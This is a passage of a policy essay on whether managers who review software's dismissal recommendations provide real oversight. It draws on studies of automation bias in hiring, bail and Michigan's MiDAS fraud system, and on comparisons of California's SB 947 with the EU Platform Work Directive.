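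*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) presents the evidence as more mixed. It cites cases in which operators caught automated errors, and designs that help people decide well. For example, software can offer a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one and let a person choose. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Sterz and her colleagues conclude that oversight works when reviewers can change the outcome, know enough about the case, control their own actions and want to prevent harm.

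Green could accept all of this and ask the employer to prove that its reviewers meet those conditions. He proposes something similar for governments, where an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that people can oversee it, and win public approval before adopting it. A private employer has no voters to ask, but a works council could partly take their place.

Green argues that the more discretion a decision needs, the smaller the software's part should be, and that people alone should make the decision if the software is also untrustworthy. Dismissal needs a great deal of discretion, so his argument supports having a human decide, but not using a poor score just because a manager signed off on it.

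Green is less convincing when he calls oversight rules circular. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult risk scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. Green replies that a score that can't change any decision is useless. But a score can be useful without being evidence. A manager could use a flag to decide which files to investigate, just as people check for a fire when a smoke alarm goes off without treating the alarm as proof.

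### Experiments with hiring and performance ratings

No one appears to have published a field experiment on managers who review software's recommendations to dismiss workers. The closest studies concern hiring and performance ratings.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people from an online panel four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's assigned group. Without AI advice, participants choosing for high-status jobs favoured the white candidates about half the time. They did so 90 per cent of the time when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, and 9 per cent of the time when it recommended only the others. Even participants who thought the advice was poor often followed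 it.

The résumés gave participants little reason to disagree with the AI, so these results don't necessarily show blind obedience. Someone choosing between equal candidates may reasonably use a recommendation to break the tie. The experiment is better evidence that someone who sees one case at a time won't correct a pattern across cases. A manager who approves dismissals one by one could similarly miss that most of the flags concern workers of one race. Some participants took a test of unconscious bias first, and their choices seemed to shift by about 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The study therefore only weakly supports bias training as a remedy.

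Professionals were much less likely to follow an AI's recommendations. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no help, some had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned them that the second could lead them to discriminate.

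Participants followed both AIs equally often, but not consistently. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The biased AI still influenced them, leading them to favour men, whereas they somewhat favoured women without help. A reviewer can therefore ignore much of a system's useful advice and still adopt some of its bias. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

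Two other studies of hiring had different results. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched by hand produced lists that were fairer to women and men than the AI's lists, and the lists were fairer when people deliberated more. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a research review, cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service companies, in which managers who made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations tended to make worse hires. Some of these managers may have had harder jobs to fill, but the finding counts against treating frequent overrides as a sign of good judgement.

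Human review had a large effect in the study most like a performance review, *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), in which managers' ratings determined workers' pay. Workers earned an average of 29 cents a round when a person rated them, 18 cents when an AI did, and 26 cents when a person rated them after seeing the AI's recommendation. Human review therefore closed nearly three-quarters of the pay gap. But the human managers may have been more generous rather than more accurate, since they rated 46 per cent of workers as advanced and the AI rated only 1 per cent that way. The managers were also fellow participants, with no boss pressing them to agree with the AI.

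### Evidence from courts and a benefits office

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from American bail judges, who decide whether defendants can go home before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city where judges see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. It compares each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

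The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm. They made better use of facts it didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime.

A bail decision is a forecast, whereas a dismissal also requires someone to establish what happened and decide whether the penalty is fair. The judges' poor forecasts therefore don't show that managers would be equally poor at investigating a jammed conveyor. But the finding about the best judges probably applies to managers too, because a manager can likewise improve on the software only if she learns something that isn't in its data.

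Other court studies are more favourable to human judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which risk scores did not make a judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the scores or a language model would have made the decisions worse, though newer language models might do better. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research, finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

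How the software presents its output can matter too. Kentucky's judges already had risk scores when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require bail money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation by itself made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges taking less of the blame if things go wrong after they follow a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) make the related theoretical argument that people may treat a recommendation as a default and be reluctant to depart from it. If so, a screen that shows the packer's record and the words "recommended action: dismiss" will probably lead to more dismissals than one that shows only the record.

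The clearest example of a failed review comes from a benefits office in Michigan. Between 2013 and 2015, the state used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings the program made alone were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had some part. The agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, so they may have prevented about half the errors, or they may simply have handled cases in which fraud was more likely.

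The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains why so many of the findings that involved staff were wrong. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them by May 2017, and 72 per cent of those reversals came from its practice of averaging people's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks and then lost her job would seem to have earned about $460 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the weeks when she claimed benefits. A member of staff who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct. Another 15 per cent of reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

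A reversal didn't always mean the claimant was innocent, because the agency also reversed wage cases when employers failed to supply weekly figures. Still, the episode shows that people who apply the same rule to the same data will repeat the software's mistake. This matters for dismissals because quota-based flags also come from simple rules.

### One thousand flags

Suppose software flags 1,000 workers for dismissal, 100 of them wrongly. A careless reviewer overturns 2 per cent of the flags at random, which spares 20 workers. Since one flag in ten is wrong, on average two of the 20 were wrongly flagged and the other 18 correctly.

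Suppose an algorithm flags 1,000 workers, 100 of them wrongly. A careful reviewer clears 60 of the 100 wrongly flagged workers and mistakenly clears 45 of the other 900, so she overturns 105 flags in total. An erratic reviewer also overturns 105 flags, but picks them at random.

| | No review | Careless | Careful | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags overturned | 0 | 20 | 105 | 105 |
| Wrongly flagged workers saved | 0 | 2 | 60 | 10.5 |
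| Rightly flagged workers cleared | 0 | 18 | 45 | 94.5 |
| Workers wrongly dismissed | 100 | 98 | 40 | 89.5 |
| Mistakes of both kinds | 100 | 116 | 85 | 184 |

The careful reviewer and the erratic one have the same override rate, 10.5 per cent, but the erratic one leaves more than twice as many workers wrongly dismissed. The best and worst of the bail judges also overruled the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

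A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If only 20 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, a perfect reviewer would overturn 2 per cent, the same as the careless one. Charette describes a disability rating system at the US veterans' agency in which staff overrode only 2 per cent of 1.4 million assessments. That was a bad sign only because other evidence showed that the system was awarding far more than human raters would have approved. Under some official guidance, a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. Taken literally, such a test would pass the erratic reviewer of bad software even though it would fail the perfect reviewer of good software.

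If all mistakes count equally, the careless reviewer is worse than no reviewer, and the careful one only reduces the total from 100 to 85. But losing a job unfairly usually harms the worker much more than keeping a weak worker harms the company, which can flag that worker again. If a wrongful dismissal counts five times as much, the careful reviewer helps a great deal, while the careless one still does slightly more harm than good.

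The benefit of human review also shrinks as the software improves. If only 20 flags were wrong, the careful reviewer would save 12 workers from wrongful dismissal but mistakenly clear 49 who were correctly flagged. To justify the review, an employer with very accurate software therefore needs either better reviewers or a good reason to consider wrongly dismissing a worker much worse than wrongly clearing one.

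### What makes a review effective

The reviewer needs time to check the facts. A manager with thirty seconds can't phone the packer or find the maintenance log, even if she doubts the software. Researchers haven't settled how much time pressure contributes to automation bias, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, notes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

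She also needs evidence that didn't come from the software. Both the Michigan reversals and the best bail judges suggest that this matters most.

The reviewer must have the authority to refuse the system's recommendation, and refusing must not damage her career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes both among its principles for oversight, and warns specifically about managers whose employers judge them by how many cases they process. The Amazon manager who had to single out the slowest workers every shift would find it hard to clear most of them. The same work recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong.

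Finally, the manager should form a view before she sees the software's score. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced over-reliance, though people preferred designs that didn't make them decide first. Green also considers the approach promising. It is harder to apply to dismissals, because a manager who receives a file will guess that the software flagged it. The employer could solve this by mixing in files that the software hadn't flagged.

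Even a good reviewer may get worse at the job over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation erodes the skills that oversight requires. A manager who only approves the system's flags will rarely interview workers or trace a fault, so she should still investigate some cases from the beginning.

Neither California's SB 947 nor the EU's Platform Work Directive meets all these conditions.

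| What the reviewer needs | SB 947 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum | Enough staff for oversight, but no minimum time per case |
| Independent evidence | Optional | Not required beforehand, though a worker can add facts in a later review |
| Authority | The employer can't use an output she rejects | Oversight staff can override the software |
| No penalty for disagreeing | No specific protection | Protection for oversight staff, but perhaps not for whoever closes an account |
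| A view formed before seeing the score | No rule | No rule |

SB 947 lets a reviewer corroborate an output with the data behind it, so a Michigan official who recalculated the average wage would have met its requirement. Restoring the independent investigation from the June draft would improve the act more than any other change. Protecting reviewers who disagree with an output would make it easier for them to reject it.

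The directive's protection for oversight staff matters because the professionals in Gaudeul's study put their company's interests first. But it would be more useful if it clearly covered the staff who close accounts, who may have a daily target. The directive's best safeguard may be the courier's right to a later review. The Amsterdam court treated Uber's reviews as "purely symbolic", which also gives platforms a reason to record more than a reviewer's approval.

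### When the reviewer takes the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". This person takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and its owners much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

Green gives the example of Detroit police arresting an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The detective should have investigated properly, but the force's leaders had chosen to give him a tool that, as the chief had admitted, was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

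An employer could treat a manager the same way. It might give her two minutes for each dismissal and no access to maintenance records, then retrain or discipline her when a tribunal finds a dismissal unfair. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so.

The conditions that Sterz and her colleagues set out for effective review, power over the outcome, knowledge of the case and self-control, also make someone morally responsible. A manager who couldn't have learned about the jam can't review the decision effectively and shouldn't be blamed for it. A manager who had the log but didn't open it deserves some blame. In both cases the employer should remain liable to the worker, because it chose the software, the deadline and the evidence.

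Blame can also distort the review. If Albright is right, managers feel safer following a recommendation than departing from it. For dismissals, this probably favours firing people, because a weak worker the manager keeps can still embarrass her, whereas a good worker she wrongly dismisses is no longer there to prove her wrong. Employers add to the pressure to agree when they ask managers to justify only their disagreements, so they should also check a sample of agreements.

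### Software that checks managers

An employer could reverse the roles by letting managers propose dismissals and using software to look for mistakes. Suppose two packers have each failed three shifts, and their manager proposes dismissing one but excuses the other, who is a friend. Software could compare the two files and flag the difference for the manager to explain. It could also compare cases across a whole company, where no human reviewer could remember them all.

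Some evidence suggests that this kind of check changes behaviour. Albright cites a 2024 study by Almog and colleagues of tennis umpires, whose calls players could challenge using the Hawk-Eye camera system. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall once Hawk-Eye was introduced, but they also called more balls in, apparently because being overruled on a wrong "out" call was more embarrassing than on a wrong "in" call. If software checks only a manager's dismissals, she might likewise dismiss fewer people and keep some she should dismiss.

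Software can also choose which decisions people should re-examine. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests a method that ranks hiring decisions by how strongly bias seems to have affected them. The top 5 per cent of the list contained 55 per cent of the candidates harmed by bias, while a random selection of the same size contained 6 per cent of them. At Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, 5 per cent of a year's disciplinary notices would be 650, few enough for someone to investigate each properly.

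But the method is designed to detect discrimination, so it would not find a packer who failed because of a jam that nobody recorded. It would also leave 45 per cent of the harmed candidates outside the top 5 per cent. It is useful for deciding which cases get extra attention, but everyone else still needs the ordinary review.

A program that can only object to dismissals is safer for workers than one that recommends them, because its false alarms delay a dismissal rather than cause one. But managers may still treat the absence of an objection as approval, which would be another form of automation bias.

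### Records that would show whether review works

Most employers could find out how well their reviewers perform. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists, which record whether a reviewer is trained or has a stop button, with tests of whether she detects errors. Only the tests would show which reviewers are careful and which are erratic.

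For each flag, the employer should record the manager's judgement before she saw the score, the software's output, her final decision and her reasons. It should also record what evidence she opened, how long she took and whether she spoke to the worker. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar design, in which people made an initial choice before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that the researchers could measure how often they adopted it. The employer's record would show automation bias if a manager was right at first and changed her mind to match a wrong score, and too little reliance on the software if she was wrong at first and ignored a correct one.

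*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that employers ask how they log overrides and whether more than one person oversees each case. But logs alone can't show who was right. To find out, independent investigators would have to re-examine a random sample of cases, including some where the manager agreed with the software.

The sample need not be very large. If investigators re-examined 400 approved dismissals from each reviewer in the example, they would expect to find about 40 wrongful ones each for the careless and erratic reviewers, but about 18 for the careful one. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Investigators would also need to re-examine some of the flags each reviewer overturned, to see how many she cleared by mistake.

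Employers could use the same method to compare different kinds of review. They might send a random half of the flagged files to managers who see the score immediately, and the rest to managers who must first speak to the worker and write down their own view. They should break down the results by race, sex and type of job, since reviewers may defer to the software more for some groups than for others. The investigators should not know which kind of review a file received, and should not see the score until they have reached their own conclusion.
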